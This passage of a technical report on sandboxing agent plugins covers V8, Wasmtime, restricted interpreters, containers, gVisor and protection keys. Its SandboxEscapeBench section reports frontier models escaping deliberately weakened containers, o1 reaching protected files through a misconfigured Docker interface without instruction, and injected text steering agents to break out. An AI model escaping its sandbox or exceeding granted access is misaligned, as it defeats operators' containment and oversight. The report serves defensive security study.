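To check whether the sandbox was simply untested and any fuzzer would have found bugs in it, the researchers extended Fuzzilli, Google's own JavaScript fuzzer, so that its scripts could overwrite sandboxed memory. They ran 384 parallel copies each of SbxBrk and the extended Fuzzilli for three days and repeated this ten times. SbxBrk found six bugs, and Fuzzilli found one of those six. The comparison somewhat favors SbxBrk, because the Fuzzilli extension was only about 350 lines and the researchers didn't consider it sophisticated. Still, having scripts corrupt memory at random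 was clearly not enough to find most of these bugs.

Over the whole project, SbxBrk found 19 security bugs. Google fixed 17 and marked two as duplicates. Grouped by cause, using the researchers' descriptions, they look like this:

| What the trusted code did wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Accepted an oversized length or malformed number, which overflowed a buffer or a size calculation | 8 |
| Read a value twice and assumed it had not changed | 4 |
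| Assumed a stored option was one of those defined in the source code | 4 |
| Used memory after releasing it | 2 |
| Used a stored table index without checking it | 1 |

Reading a value twice is called a double fetch. V8's function for sorting arrays of numbers had this flaw. It read the array's length, then read the size again to allocate a buffer outside the sandbox. It copied the data into the buffer and sorted as many elements as the first read had indicated. If an attacker changed the array between the two reads, the sort could run past the end of the buffer and overwrite trusted memory. Ordinary input checks wouldn't catch this, because a value can change after it passes the check.

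The four bugs with undefined options involve choices stored as small numbers, for instance 0, 1 or 2 for three kinds of message. V8's code handled every defined number but had no instruction for any other, which is reasonable as long as only V8 writes the number. The researchers believe nobody had recognised this class of bug in the sandbox before. After the reports, V8's developers opened a general task to harden such code.

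One bug appeared only in some builds. The source code stores a table index in the sandbox and then uses it. An optimising compiler will probably keep the index in a register, out of the attacker's reach. Without optimisation, the compiled code reads the index back from the sandbox, where an attacker may have changed it. Bars and colleagues built V8 with two versions of the same compiler, from July 2024 and January 2025, to see how common such differences could be. The number of reads changed on 2.84 per cent of the source lines that read memory. Most of those changes may be harmless, but they mean that a reviewer can't locate the whole sandbox boundary by reading the source code.

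None of the 19 bugs alone would let a web page take over a computer, because an attacker would first need a different bug to gain control of the heap, and Chrome also runs V8 inside a restricted process. The bugs occurred when trusted code mishandled something it had read from inside the region. None involved a 40-bit offset pointing outside it.

Any trusted code that reads sandboxed data is therefore part of the boundary. In V8, this includes much of the JavaScript engine. The support desk's runtime needs to read only a length and a block of text from its PDF converter, so its developers have far less code to get right, as long as they don't share richer data structures with the plugin. Bars and colleagues suggest testing Firefox's RLBox in the same way, since its tainted types already mark where data crosses the boundary.

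### When the compiler is wrong

Wasmtime, the runtime in Willison's plugin, has a narrower interface than V8's heap sandbox, but its safety depends on its compilers. On April 9, 2026, Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. They had found 11 of them in a three-week search with LLM tools, and a user found the twelfth, a minor one, in ordinary use.

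Wasmtime belongs to the Bytecode Alliance, a group of companies and universities that develops Wasm software. In *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the alliance reports that the team built a system of several LLM agents that read the source code, proposed possible flaws and tried to confirm each one with a working test. The developers aimed it at the most sensitive code, chiefly Wasmtime's two compilers, Cranelift and the newer Winch. Returns diminished after the first week, and the search found no new security flaws after the second. The tool may have found all it could, which doesn't show that no flaws remained.

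Two of the 11 flaws were critical and could let a module escape the sandbox. The rest ranged from crashes and small data leaks to an out-of-bounds write. Six were in the compilers, four of them in Winch. Three more were in the code that converts text passed between Wasm components. The developers had fuzzed that code only with valid text, so they never tested it on the malformed strings that a hostile component would send.

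*CVE-2026-34971* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the critical flaw in Cranelift. The flaw affected Wasm's 64-bit memories, which rely on explicit checks instead of guard pages. The compiled program calculates an address, compares it with the memory's size, and then reads or writes there.

Processors can often do part of an address calculation inside the read instruction itself, and Cranelift uses this when the calculation has a suitable form. On 64-bit ARM processors, it tested for that form incorrectly and sometimes substituted an instruction that read from a different address than the one the bounds check had used. For example, if a module had 1,000 bytes of memory and the correct calculation gave position 40, the check would approve position 40 but the read could go to position 40,000. A module that exploited this could read and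 write any memory in the host process.

The flaw was harmless under Wasmtime's default settings. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a Julia language database, notes that hosts allow 64-bit memories by default, but the escape also required the host to have disabled Wasmtime's protections against Spectre. Those protections happen to make Cranelift generate a different kind of read, so the faulty substitution never occurs. They also turn off automatically when a host configures Wasmtime not to use processor faults to detect errors. The software company Red Hat, in *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), called disabling the protections "highly discouraged" and stated that none of its products was vulnerable by default.

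The other critical flaw was in Winch, which a host has to select in place of Cranelift. Winch sometimes put a 32-bit memory index in a 64-bit register and wrongly assumed the upper half was zero. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime with Winch compiler backend on aarch64 may allow a sandbox-escaping memory* (2026) reports that the first working demonstration reached up to 32 KiB before the module's memory or about 4 GiB after it, regardless of guard pages or explicit checks. Variants might reach any memory in the process. The demonstration worked on ARM. The same error exists on x86-64 but may not be exploitable there.

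Hosts that kept the defaults were therefore safe from both escapes, as were hosts that used Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common combination in production. In the Cranelift case, however, the Spectre protections blocked the flaw only by coincidence.

An attacker can exploit either flaw only through a module that contains particular instructions. Someone who writes a hostile plugin can include them, but an honest PDF converter that is hijacked may not contain them. Willison's plugin has a similar advantage, because an attacker who steers the model chooses the Python program but not the Wasm instructions of the interpreter that runs it. Compiler flaws should therefore be harder to exploit if operators install only modules from a known source and run agent-written code in an interpreter.

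### What the maintainers concluded, and what came later

Wasmtime's maintainers had already done much of what security engineers recommend. They wrote it mostly in memory-safe Rust, fuzzed it continuously and audited the libraries it uses. They also had a formal proof of the rules Cranelift uses to turn Wasm operations into machine instructions. But the Cranelift flaw entered the code in version 32, and nobody had updated the formal model to match. When the team updated the model after the discovery, the proof tool flagged the same bug.

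The Bytecode Alliance plans to run the proof automatically on every change to those rules. It also plans to require an LLM search before any new feature gets the project's highest level of support, and to look for a way to fuzz continuously on ARM, which its current service doesn't offer. The maintainers say they will keep using LLM tools permanently, since the tools found long-standing flaws in Wasmtime. Attackers can run similar searches, so companies that embed Wasmtime have less time than before to install each fix.

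Crichton (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30*, announced another release, which fixed nothing above moderate severity. The more serious problems after that were mostly in the host functions for files, which belong to a standard set called the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI). Crichton and Hickey (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, reported a high-severity flaw that let a module get around a host's ban on writing to a file by asking to open and truncate it. In July, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE (2026), in *CVE-2026-58494*, recorded a medium-severity flaw in the code for renaming and linking files. That code checked the permissions on the folders but not on the files, so a module could overwrite a file it was only supposed to read.

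A still later fix closed a flaw that let modules reach files outside the folders the host had given them. RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust software, rates this one 8.8 out of 10 in *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026). It also lists *Guest controlled-size host heap allocation through WASIp3 streams* (2026), a flaw that let a module decide how much memory the host set aside for it.

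None of these later flaws lets a module address the host's memory directly. A sandbox can correctly confine a module's memory reads and writes while a host function opens the wrong file for the module. A PDF converter that takes bytes and returns text needs no file functions, and the file flaws would not have affected a host that supplied none.

### Proving a verifier correct

Instead of repeatedly hunting for bugs, developers can use formal verification to prove that a whole class of bug can't occur. Sotoudeh and Yedidia did this for the verifier in Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), which gives each program a 4 GiB sandbox on 64-bit ARM. Earlier versions of LFI had accepted unsafe programs because its developers hadn't noticed that some permitted instructions change registers in unexpected ways.

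The proof rests on an invariant, a condition on the processor's registers that must hold before and after every instruction. Call it I. It requires the following:

- the base register holds the start of the sandbox, and this never changes;
- the register used for memory addresses and the stack pointer both stay inside the sandbox or within 128 MiB of its edges;
- the next instruction to run is inside the sandbox;
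- the register for return addresses points into the sandbox or to one of three approved entry points in the runtime.

Write s for the state of the processor before an instruction and s′ for its state afterwards. For every permitted instruction, Sotoudeh and Yedidia proved that

    if I(s) holds, then no access outside the sandbox succeeds,
    and either the program stops or I(s′) holds.

If the invariant holds when the program starts, it holds after the first instruction, therefore after the second, and so on for as long as the program runs, regardless of the order of its instructions.

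LFI needs the 128 MiB allowance because a program can read from the stack and move the stack pointer in the same instruction, which may leave the pointer just below the sandbox. The runtime leaves 4 GiB of unmapped addresses on each side of the sandbox, so the next memory access through the pointer causes a fault and ends the program. A hostile program can't cross this zone in small steps, because each step also accesses memory and the first access outside the sandbox causes a fault.

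An ARM instruction is 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion possible instructions. The researchers ran the verifier on every one to see which it accepts. For each accepted instruction, they used an automated solver to search for a starting state that satisfies the invariant but leads to a forbidden access. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two memory layouts. They found no bugs in the current verifier, but they did find errors and omissions in LFI's written specification, including in its description of how programs call the runtime and which addresses must stay unmapped around the first and last sandboxes.

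The result assumes that the runtime sets up memory correctly and handles the program's requests safely, and that the formal description of the ARM processor is accurate. The researchers removed parts of that description that deal with atomic instructions, which programs use to coordinate threads, because they weren't studying race conditions. Where the rules for ARM processors leave the order of two events open, the researchers assumed the worst order. LFI also runs on x86-64, but the verifier there has to recognise short sequences of instructions, and there are too many to try one by one.

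This is a strong defence against a flaw like the one in Cranelift. The LFI verifier inspects the finished machine code, so a compiler error can break the plugin or make the verifier reject it, but can't produce an accepted program that reads the host's memory. The proof would not prevent the kinds of bug that SbxBrk found, or errors in WASI's file functions, because both are in trusted code on the host's side.

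### Spectre

The proof also doesn't cover Spectre attacks, which exploit the way a processor guesses the outcome of a check and runs the following instructions early. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results of those instructions and continues on the correct path.

Work that a processor does speculatively and then discards can still leave traces. A hostile plugin can train the processor to expect in-range addresses, then supply one that is out of range. The processor briefly reads a secret byte from the host's memory and uses it to choose which of 256 locations to load next. It soon discards both values, but the chosen location stays in the cache, a small store of recently used memory. The plugin can then time a read of each location, and the fast one reveals the byte. Under the rules of the instruction set, the plugin never made a forbidden access, so a verifier based on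 those rules would not reject it.

The 1993 design forced addresses into range, which left no range check for the processor to mispredict. But processors also predict where jumps will land, and a wrong prediction could start execution just past the instruction that forces the address into range.

In-process isolation is most vulnerable because the plugin and the host's secrets share an address space. When they run in separate processes, the plugin normally has no address for the host's private memory. Separation doesn't solve the problem completely, because programs on the same processor may still share caches and the records the processor uses for prediction.

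The Bytecode Alliance lists protections against Spectre among Wasmtime's safeguards, and Wasmtime's documentation describes them as basic. They cover table lookups, some jumps and explicit memory checks, and the developers expect to add more as research continues.

*Swivel* (Narayan and colleagues, 2021) presents a more thorough defence, a compiler that hardens Wasm against Spectre. It divides a program into blocks that jump only at the end, and puts the instruction that confines an address in the same block as the access it protects. It also controls how the processor predicts the jumps between blocks. The versions that rule the attacks out by design slowed a set of standard test programs by 3.3 to 240.2 per cent. Other versions, which only make the attacks unlikely by randomising the layout of memory, slowed them by at most 10.3 per cent. Earlier defences, which insert special instructions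 to stop the processor from running ahead, had overheads 9 to 36 times as large as Swivel's.

At the worst of those figures, a conversion that normally takes one second would take 3.4 seconds. A support desk could probably tolerate that, since it also has to wait for the model, but it could also run the converter in a separate process with little extra overhead. Spectre attacks also require the attacker to run carefully arranged code and measure very short times. A hostile plugin is well placed to do both if the host gives it a precise clock. An attacker who has only a malformed PDF and the converter's existing code would find it much harder.

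### Restricted Python and JavaScript

Many agent frameworks rely on a lighter kind of software sandbox. The model writes a short program in Python or JavaScript, and the framework runs it in an interpreter from which the developers have removed dangerous features, such as the ability to import the module that starts other programs. This kind of sandbox uses no processor feature or verifier, and the interpreter usually runs with all the agent's rights.

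Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing Python, includes an executor of this type. It runs the model's program one expression at a time and permits only approved imports and functions. It had at least two recorded escapes in 2025. In CVE-2025-5120, attackers could use approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. In CVE-2025-9959, the executor left some uses of "dunder" attributes unblocked. These attributes have double underscores at each end of their names and let Python programs inspect their own internals. According to the public record of that flaw, exploiting it requires prompt injection, because the attacker has to get the model to write the malicious program. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and it offers remote and container-based alternatives.

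The JavaScript library vm2 tries to contain untrusted code within a Node.js process by wrapping every object that passes between the code and its host. Its maintainer abandoned the project in 2023 after a series of escapes and later revived it. Another critical escape, CVE-2026-22709, became public in January 2026. It involved promises, which are objects that represent a future result. vm2 cleaned the values that passed through its own promises but not those that passed through the engine's built-in promises, which some ordinary JavaScript functions return.

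Developers keep missing such paths because a Python program can start from almost any value and find its class, then related classes, and from there code that opens files or starts other programs. JavaScript objects have similar links. To remove file access, a developer has to cut every route to it, including routes through error messages, text formatting and features added in later versions of the language, because an attacker needs only one. For a Wasm module, a developer only has to review the finite list of functions that the host supplies.

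These filters are still useful against accidents. If a model carelessly writes a command that would delete a folder, a restricted interpreter will probably refuse to run it. The filters have a much worse record against deliberate attempts to escape, and text from a stranger can lead a model to make such attempts without any change to the software.

Running Python inside Wasm doesn't help if the host gives the code back the access that Wasm removed. Pyodide, a full version of Python compiled to Wasm, runs inside a JavaScript engine and lets Python code use JavaScript objects. In a browser, those objects have only the limited rights of a web page, but in Node.js they may be able to open files and start programs.

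n8n, a platform for automating office tasks that people also use to build agents, ran its users' Python code in Pyodide. CVE-2025-68668, published in December 2025, allowed anyone who could edit a workflow to run commands on the machine with n8n's own rights. Version 2.0 replaced Pyodide with ordinary Python in a separate "task runner", which again filtered the code for dangerous features. Within weeks, CVE-2026-0863 showed that an attacker could get past the new filter by combining text formatting with error handling.

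What the attacker gained from that second escape depended on where the task runner was. In n8n's internal mode, the runner was a subprocess on the same machine, and an escape could lead to a full takeover. In external mode, the attacker's code ended up in a container separate from the main application.

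## How well do containers hold against an agent that tries to get out?

Much agent software relies on containers like the one that holds n8n's external task runner. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that the largest cloud providers typically use stronger isolation, while open-source agents and developers' own machines mostly use Docker, a tool for running containers. The support desk's PDF converter can run in a container without being recompiled to Wasm or having checks added to its machine code.

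### What a container is made of

A container's processes run on the host like any others, although the container looks like a separate machine from the inside. PrivSec.dev's *docker and oci hardening* describes Linux containers as "glorified namespaces at their core".

A namespace is a private set of names for one kind of resource. The converter might be process 1 in its own process namespace and see no other processes, while the host lists it as process 4127. Other namespaces give it its own file tree, network connections and user accounts. Control groups limit its memory and processor time, so a PDF that sends the converter into an endless loop can't take what other programs need.

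Programs use kernel services through system calls, and Linux has several hundred of them. Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, blocks the ones a program doesn't need. A PDF converter, for example, doesn't need to load new code into the kernel. Linux also divides the administrator's power into separate privileges, such as the right to configure the network, and an operator can withhold them individually. Linux calls these privileges "capabilities", but they belong to a process and don't name a particular resource, so they aren't capabilities in the sense of unforgeable references.

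Much of a container's protection comes from the filters and privileges. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which these, together with system-wide access rules, blocked 67.57 per cent of the attacks that tried to gain extra rights, compared with 21.62 per cent for namespaces and control groups alone.

All these restrictions depend on one kernel, which the host and every container share. When the converter opens a file, the kernel applies the filter, looks for the file in the converter's own tree and checks permissions. The kernel also keeps the records of each process's namespaces and privileges in its own memory. A program that exploits a kernel bug to write to that memory can change its own records and remove the restrictions. A filter reduces the amount of kernel code the program can attack, but the converter needs some system calls, and the code that handles them may have bugs.

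### Answering system calls outside the kernel

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts another program between the container and the host's kernel. This program, the Sentry, does a kernel's job for the sandboxed software but runs as an ordinary process.

When the converter makes a system call to read a file, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry handles it with its own code. If the data is in a file on the host, the Sentry makes its own read call to the host. gVisor's *Security Model* states that no system call passes straight through to the host, so the converter can't send arguments of its choosing to the host's kernel.

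A simpler tool could inspect each system call and allow the safe ones, but gVisor's developers point out that an approved call still reaches the host's kernel and any bug in the code that handles it. Another thread can also change the call's arguments after the check, which is the same kind of error as the double fetches in V8.

An attacker who takes control of the Sentry still has to get past the host's kernel, using only the small set of system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The Sentry can't open files or create network sockets on the host unless the operator's settings allow direct file access or host networking. Its developers wrote it in Go, a memory-safe language, and fuzz it continuously.

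gVisor slows system calls down by intercepting them, and a program that needs an unusual kernel feature may not run, because gVisor's Sentry has to implement every feature itself. A PDF converter probably needs few such features. gVisor generally doesn't stop hardware side channels such as Spectre, and it relies on the host's control groups to keep a program from using up memory or processor time.

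### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well agents can break out of ordinary containers. They released it in March 2026 and have since revised the paper.

Each task runs a container inside a virtual machine and places a secret string in a file on that machine, outside the container. The agent gets network access and a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container. It succeeds only if it submits the exact string. If it escapes the container, the virtual machine still confines it. The prompt describes the work as authorised security research and tells the agent to escape, but doesn't name the weakness to exploit.

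The 18 tasks cover three layers. Four concern orchestration software, such as Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime that configures and starts each container, and six concern the kernel. The researchers planted a weakness in every task and wrote a solution to confirm that it could be exploited. Eight of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving the container full administrator privileges, exposing the interface that controls Docker, or sharing a writable folder from the host. The other ten are published flaws from 2016 to 2024, for which fixes exist.

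An expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 (an obvious mistake that takes under ten minutes to exploit) to 5 (a sophisticated attack that takes an hour or two). Nine models then had five attempts at each task, with a limit per attempt of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50 per cent of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent. Both succeeded every time at difficulties 1 and 2 and about 40 per cent of the time at difficulty 3. No model solved a task at difficulty 4 or 5.

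GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, scored only 0.27. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made it a less capable agent, but it also stopped using its tools before it ran out of tokens in 92.3 per cent of its failed runs. About 46 per cent of all its runs contained a message that looked like a refusal. The Claude models in the first test never stopped early. The scores therefore depend on whether a model refuses or stops early as well as on its skill, and an attacker might find a prompt that makes such a model continue.

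### Newer models and a larger budget

For the revision, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 84 per cent of its runs. The table groups the revised results by type of weakness and counts a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once.

| Model | Token limit | Configuration mistakes solved (of 8) | Published flaws solved (of 10) | Successful runs |
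|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 6 | 0 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 8 | 1 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 8 | 2 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 8 | 7 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 8 | 6 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 8 | 6 | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 8 | 10 | 84% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 could already exploit every configuration mistake. The newer models were better at exploiting the published flaws, but the larger token budget may explain part of that gain. In the first test, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

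The revised paper gives three figures for Opus 4.5. Its text repeats the original 0.49, but its full table gives 0.52 and includes two successful runs on a difficulty-5 kernel task. Both figures measure how often a single attempt succeeds. The paper also gives 56 per cent, which matches the share of tasks the model solved at least once (10 of 18). That figure measures how many kinds of weakness the model can exploit.

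Five attempts per task is a small sample. If all n attempts fail, the researchers' method of calculating a 95 per cent confidence interval puts the upper limit on the true success rate at

    z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

If a model fails all five attempts at a task, the upper limit of the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its success rate is 3.84 / 8.84, or about 43 per cent. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve the task.

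An attacker may also be able to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

    1 − (1 − p)^k

Mythos Preview succeeded once in five runs on its hardest task. If its true success rate is 0.2, it would have about an 89 per cent chance of escaping at least once in ten attempts. Many runs in the first test cost around one dollar, though runs that use far more tokens cost more.

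Mythos Preview did better at difficulty 5 (87 per cent) than at difficulty 4 (30 per cent). The ratings estimate how long a human expert would need, and a second expert rated both difficulty-4 tasks at only 3. The difficulty-4 tasks involved flaws in orchestration software, whereas two of the three difficulty-5 tasks involved old kernel flaws with published exploit code, which the models may have learned in training.

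All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs ended with the test environment broken, typically early in the attempt, so its score might have been higher in a sturdier one. The researchers counted 75 such crashes across the newer models. In 18 of them, the virtual machine stopped responding, usually after the agent attacked the kernel. On a real host, a failed escape like that could take down every other container, although it would also alert the operator.

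### From planted flaws to real hosts

Every task in the benchmark had a known, planted flaw, so the results show how well an agent can exploit an existing weakness, not how likely it is to escape a patched, carefully configured container. Nobody was monitoring the agents or trying to stop them. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that the public tasks cover only known classes of weakness, and that AISI keeps a private set for its own tests.

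The instruction to escape matters less when an attacker is involved, since the attacker can supply it. Some agents have also left their intended environment without being told to. Marchand and colleagues cite a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured Docker interface on the test host and used it to read protected files. During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four escape routes that Marchand and colleagues hadn't planned. Two relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine software, and two used kernel flaws other than the planted ones.

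In the first test, no agent discovered a new flaw. Marchand and colleagues concluded that correctly configured, up-to-date containers were still appropriate for the models of the time. They also advised developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. The two positions are compatible because many real containers are misconfigured and out of date.

Keeping the host up to date is difficult. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* describes a bug in Linux's packet-filtering code in which one wrong exclamation mark reversed a test. The bug let a program without special rights take over the host from inside a container. A fix appeared on February 5, 2026, and on June 8 the security company Exodus Intelligence published a full technical account of the attack. Anyone able to follow that account could then use the attack against an operator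 who still hadn't installed the fix.

AI tools have also begun to find new kernel flaws. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that an AI system built by the security company XBOW found a serious one in code that few people had reviewed. Exploiting it requires permission to administer the network, which a plugin such as a PDF converter doesn't need. Another security company, Depthfirst, argues that containers are no longer a security boundary, and counts 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. A well-restricted container is in less danger than that number suggests, because a program inside it can reach only part of the kernel's code. Both companies sell AI security products, so they benefit when people worry about these flaws.

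### If an attacker controls the plugin

Someone who writes a hostile plugin can escape without a skilled model by putting a published exploit in the plugin's code and waiting for someone to install it on an unpatched host. An attacker who hijacks the support desk's converter controls a program inside the container, which is roughly where the agents in the benchmark start. The attacker's position is considerably weaker if the operator has removed administrator rights and network access.

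Some plugins run commands for the agent, so injected text can make the agent use its own skills to try to escape the container. An attacker who knows the host's weakness can describe it in the injected text. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 what kind of weakness a task contained, its success rate on hard tasks doubled. The same hints made little difference to GPT-5.

The support desk can block most of the escape routes the benchmark tested by running the converter without administrator rights, shared host folders or access to Docker's controls, and by installing kernel updates promptly. The remaining danger comes mainly from flaws that nobody has fixed yet in the kernel code behind the few system calls the converter needs. gVisor would keep the converter from calling that code directly. Marchand and colleagues tested ordinary Docker containers and Kubernetes pods, so their scores don't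 measure how often an agent could escape from gVisor.

A developer could also compile a plugin as simple as the PDF converter to Wasm and run it inside the container. The kernel, which is the container's main weakness, would then be much harder to attack, because an attacker would first need a flaw in the Wasm runtime or its host functions.

### The advice to use a hypervisor

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends isolation by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, where workloads need strong separation. Marchand and colleagues cite this advice to support their warning about plain Docker. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. The usual reason for preferring this arrangement, given in MITRE's *MID 015*, is that an operating-system kernel typically exposes more for an attacker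 to exploit than a hypervisor does.

The NCSC published guidance on AI agents in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, and to use robust sandboxes for higher-risk work. It also warns that agents may find weaknesses in those sandboxes and escape. DIGIT reports that the guidance grades isolation from none, where the agent runs alongside other workloads, up to dedicated hardware. An operator can therefore choose a level to suit the risk.

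NVIDIA recommends using virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022) quotes Microsoft as saying that Windows containers provide a security boundary only when a hypervisor isolates them.

gVisor's developers object that virtualisation hardware doesn't by itself make a system more secure. The host still has to run code that imitates devices such as network cards, and that code can have bugs. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports an October 2026 case in which a researcher escaped from a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, through a flaw in the host kernel's networking code.

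## What does hardware isolation add?

In the October 2026 escape, the processor kept the microVM's memory separate from the host's, but the flaw was in host software. Hardware isolation always splits the work between the processor and software. The processor checks each memory access against a set of permissions, with little or no slowdown to the running program. Software sets those permissions and answers the requests that cross the boundary.

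Hardware isolation mechanisms vary greatly in how much software they rely on. Memory protection keys separate parts of a single process and need a code checker much like the one in software fault isolation (SFI). A virtual machine needs a hypervisor and emulated devices. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program from the host's operating system, but this protection depends on the processor's firmware.

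### Memory protection keys

An operating system divides memory into pages and keeps a table of what a program may do with each one. The program must call the kernel to change the table. Intel's memory protection keys, which recent AMD processors also support, label every page with a key, a number from 0 to 15. A 32-bit register holds two bits for each key. One bit blocks reads and writes to pages with that key, and the other blocks only writes. The processor checks the register at every read and write.

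Suppose the support desk's agent loads the PDF converter into its own process. The runtime keeps its credentials on memory pages with key 1 and puts everything the converter needs on pages with key 0. It blocks access to the key 1 pages just before calling the converter and restores it afterwards. If the converter tries to read the credentials, the processor raises a fault. The converter contains no inserted address checks, so it runs at full speed.

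A program can write to the register without calling the kernel, which makes switching fast. Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues (2018), in *ERIM*, put the time for one write at 11 to 260 processor cycles. At the upper figure, 100,000 switches a second on a 2.6 GHz processor take up

    100,000 × 260 / 2,600,000,000 = 0.01

or 1 per cent of the processor's time. But an attacker who hijacks the converter can write to the register too, and a single such instruction would unlock the credentials.

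ERIM inspects machine code before letting it run because two x86 instructions can change the register that controls access to protected memory. ERIM accepts the usual one only if the next instructions either enter trusted code at an approved point or check the register and stop the program if the protected memory is now open. The other instruction restores saved processor state, and ERIM requires a similar check after it.

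The converter reaches trusted code through a call gate, a short sequence that opens the protected memory, runs the trusted function, closes the memory and checks the register before returning. The final check is needed even though the gate has just set the register to a safe value, because an attacker could jump straight to the closing instruction with a different value prepared. Unlike SFI, ERIM doesn't need to restrict where the plugin jumps, because of these checks.

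Because x86 instructions vary in length, the bytes of a forbidden instruction can appear by accident inside a longer one or across the boundary between two, and a hijacked program could jump to them. ERIM scans for these sequences and supplies a tool that rewrites them into harmless equivalents. It also intercepts requests to make new memory executable, so no page runs unscanned.

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues tested ERIM on the web server NGINX, using it to protect each session's encryption key. Throughput fell by up to 4.8 per cent with ERIM, up to 14.4 per cent with a method that uses the processor's virtualisation features, and up to 65 per cent with separate kernel-managed page tables.

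Fast switching matters little for a converter that is called once per PDF. It matters more that memory protection keys can confine existing compiled code with little or no change. However, ERIM's guarantees assume that the kernel, the hardware and a small library are secure, and that the trusted component has no exploitable bugs, which is a lot to assume of an agent's runtime. ERIM also does not address side-channel attacks, and the converter and the credentials share an address space, as they do under SFI. An agent with more than 15 or so plugins would run out of keys.

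### How the kernel gets around the keys

Memory protection keys restrict which memory a plugin can access directly, but the plugin can still make system calls. In *PKU Pitfalls*, Connor, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) used these calls to bypass ERIM and a similar system, Hodor. They made the kernel a confused deputy that carried out accesses the plugin could not make itself. Some Linux system calls read or change a process's memory without checking the key register, because the kernel treats a process as a single party and its designers never expected one part to hide data from another.

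*Garmr* (Voulimeneas, Vinck and colleagues, 2021) sorts the attacks by cause. Some exploit services that ignore the keys. Others change code after the inspector has approved it, for example through races between threads, which resemble the double fetches in V8. Still others alter the page labels or the copy of the register that the kernel saves when it interrupts a program.

One remedy is to intercept the plugin's system calls and block the dangerous ones. Connor and colleagues tried this with Linux's debugging interface, which passes each call to a separate monitoring process, and found that the performance overhead was high. Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues report in *Jenny* that this method reduces NGINX's throughput by 60 per cent.

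Later designs are faster and cover more attacks. Voulimeneas and colleagues found two further flaws in Hodor's method of watching for dangerous instructions. Their system, Garmr, stops the known attacks except those that use the saved register. Jenny also stops those attacks, slows NGINX by 0 to 5 per cent, and explicitly includes malicious plugins in its threat model. But Schrammel and colleagues also read the documentation and found more kernel services that ignore the keys. They left an automated search for the rest to others, so nobody knows whether their list is complete.

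Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Tsai and colleagues (2024) presented nexpoline, another way to control system calls, because the debugging interface was slow and Linux's built-in filter supported only limited policies. Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues observe in *Secpoline* that most existing designs still need a separate monitoring process or kernel support. Their system puts the monitor inside the process it watches and uses protection keys to keep the program from tampering with the monitor. They too assume that the operating system and hardware have no bugs, and they exclude side channels.

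Such a system is also difficult to maintain. When Voulimeneas and colleagues repeated the ERIM experiments, they succeeded on the original version of Linux but not on a newer one. The rewriting tool couldn't remove every unsafe sequence from the newer standard libraries, so ERIM stopped even trivial programs. This failure is safe, but an operator would have to weaken the check to run the programs.

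A separate process looks like the better choice for the PDF converter. The converter needs very few system calls, while the agent's runtime needs files and the network. If the two share a process, Linux's built-in filter can't distinguish the converter's calls from the runtime's. The converter can have its own strict filter if it runs in a separate process.

### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which believes it is managing real memory. The processor translates every address twice:

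    address used by the converter → address in the guest's memory
    address in the guest's memory → address in the host's real memory

The guest's kernel controls the table for the first step, and the hypervisor controls the table for the second. An attacker who takes over the converter and then the guest's kernel can rewrite the first table to point anywhere in the guest's memory. The second table still has no entries for the agent's credentials on the host or for another guest's data, so the processor blocks any attempt to reach them. A container uses the host's kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel controls the host.

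The guest still needs host software to receive the PDF and return the text. Many virtual machines use a standard called virtio for this. A driver in the guest puts data in a buffer in shared memory, adds a descriptor with the buffer's address and length to a queue, and signals the virtual device, a program that usually runs on the host. The program reads the descriptor, processes the buffer, writes any reply into memory the guest has supplied, and signals back.

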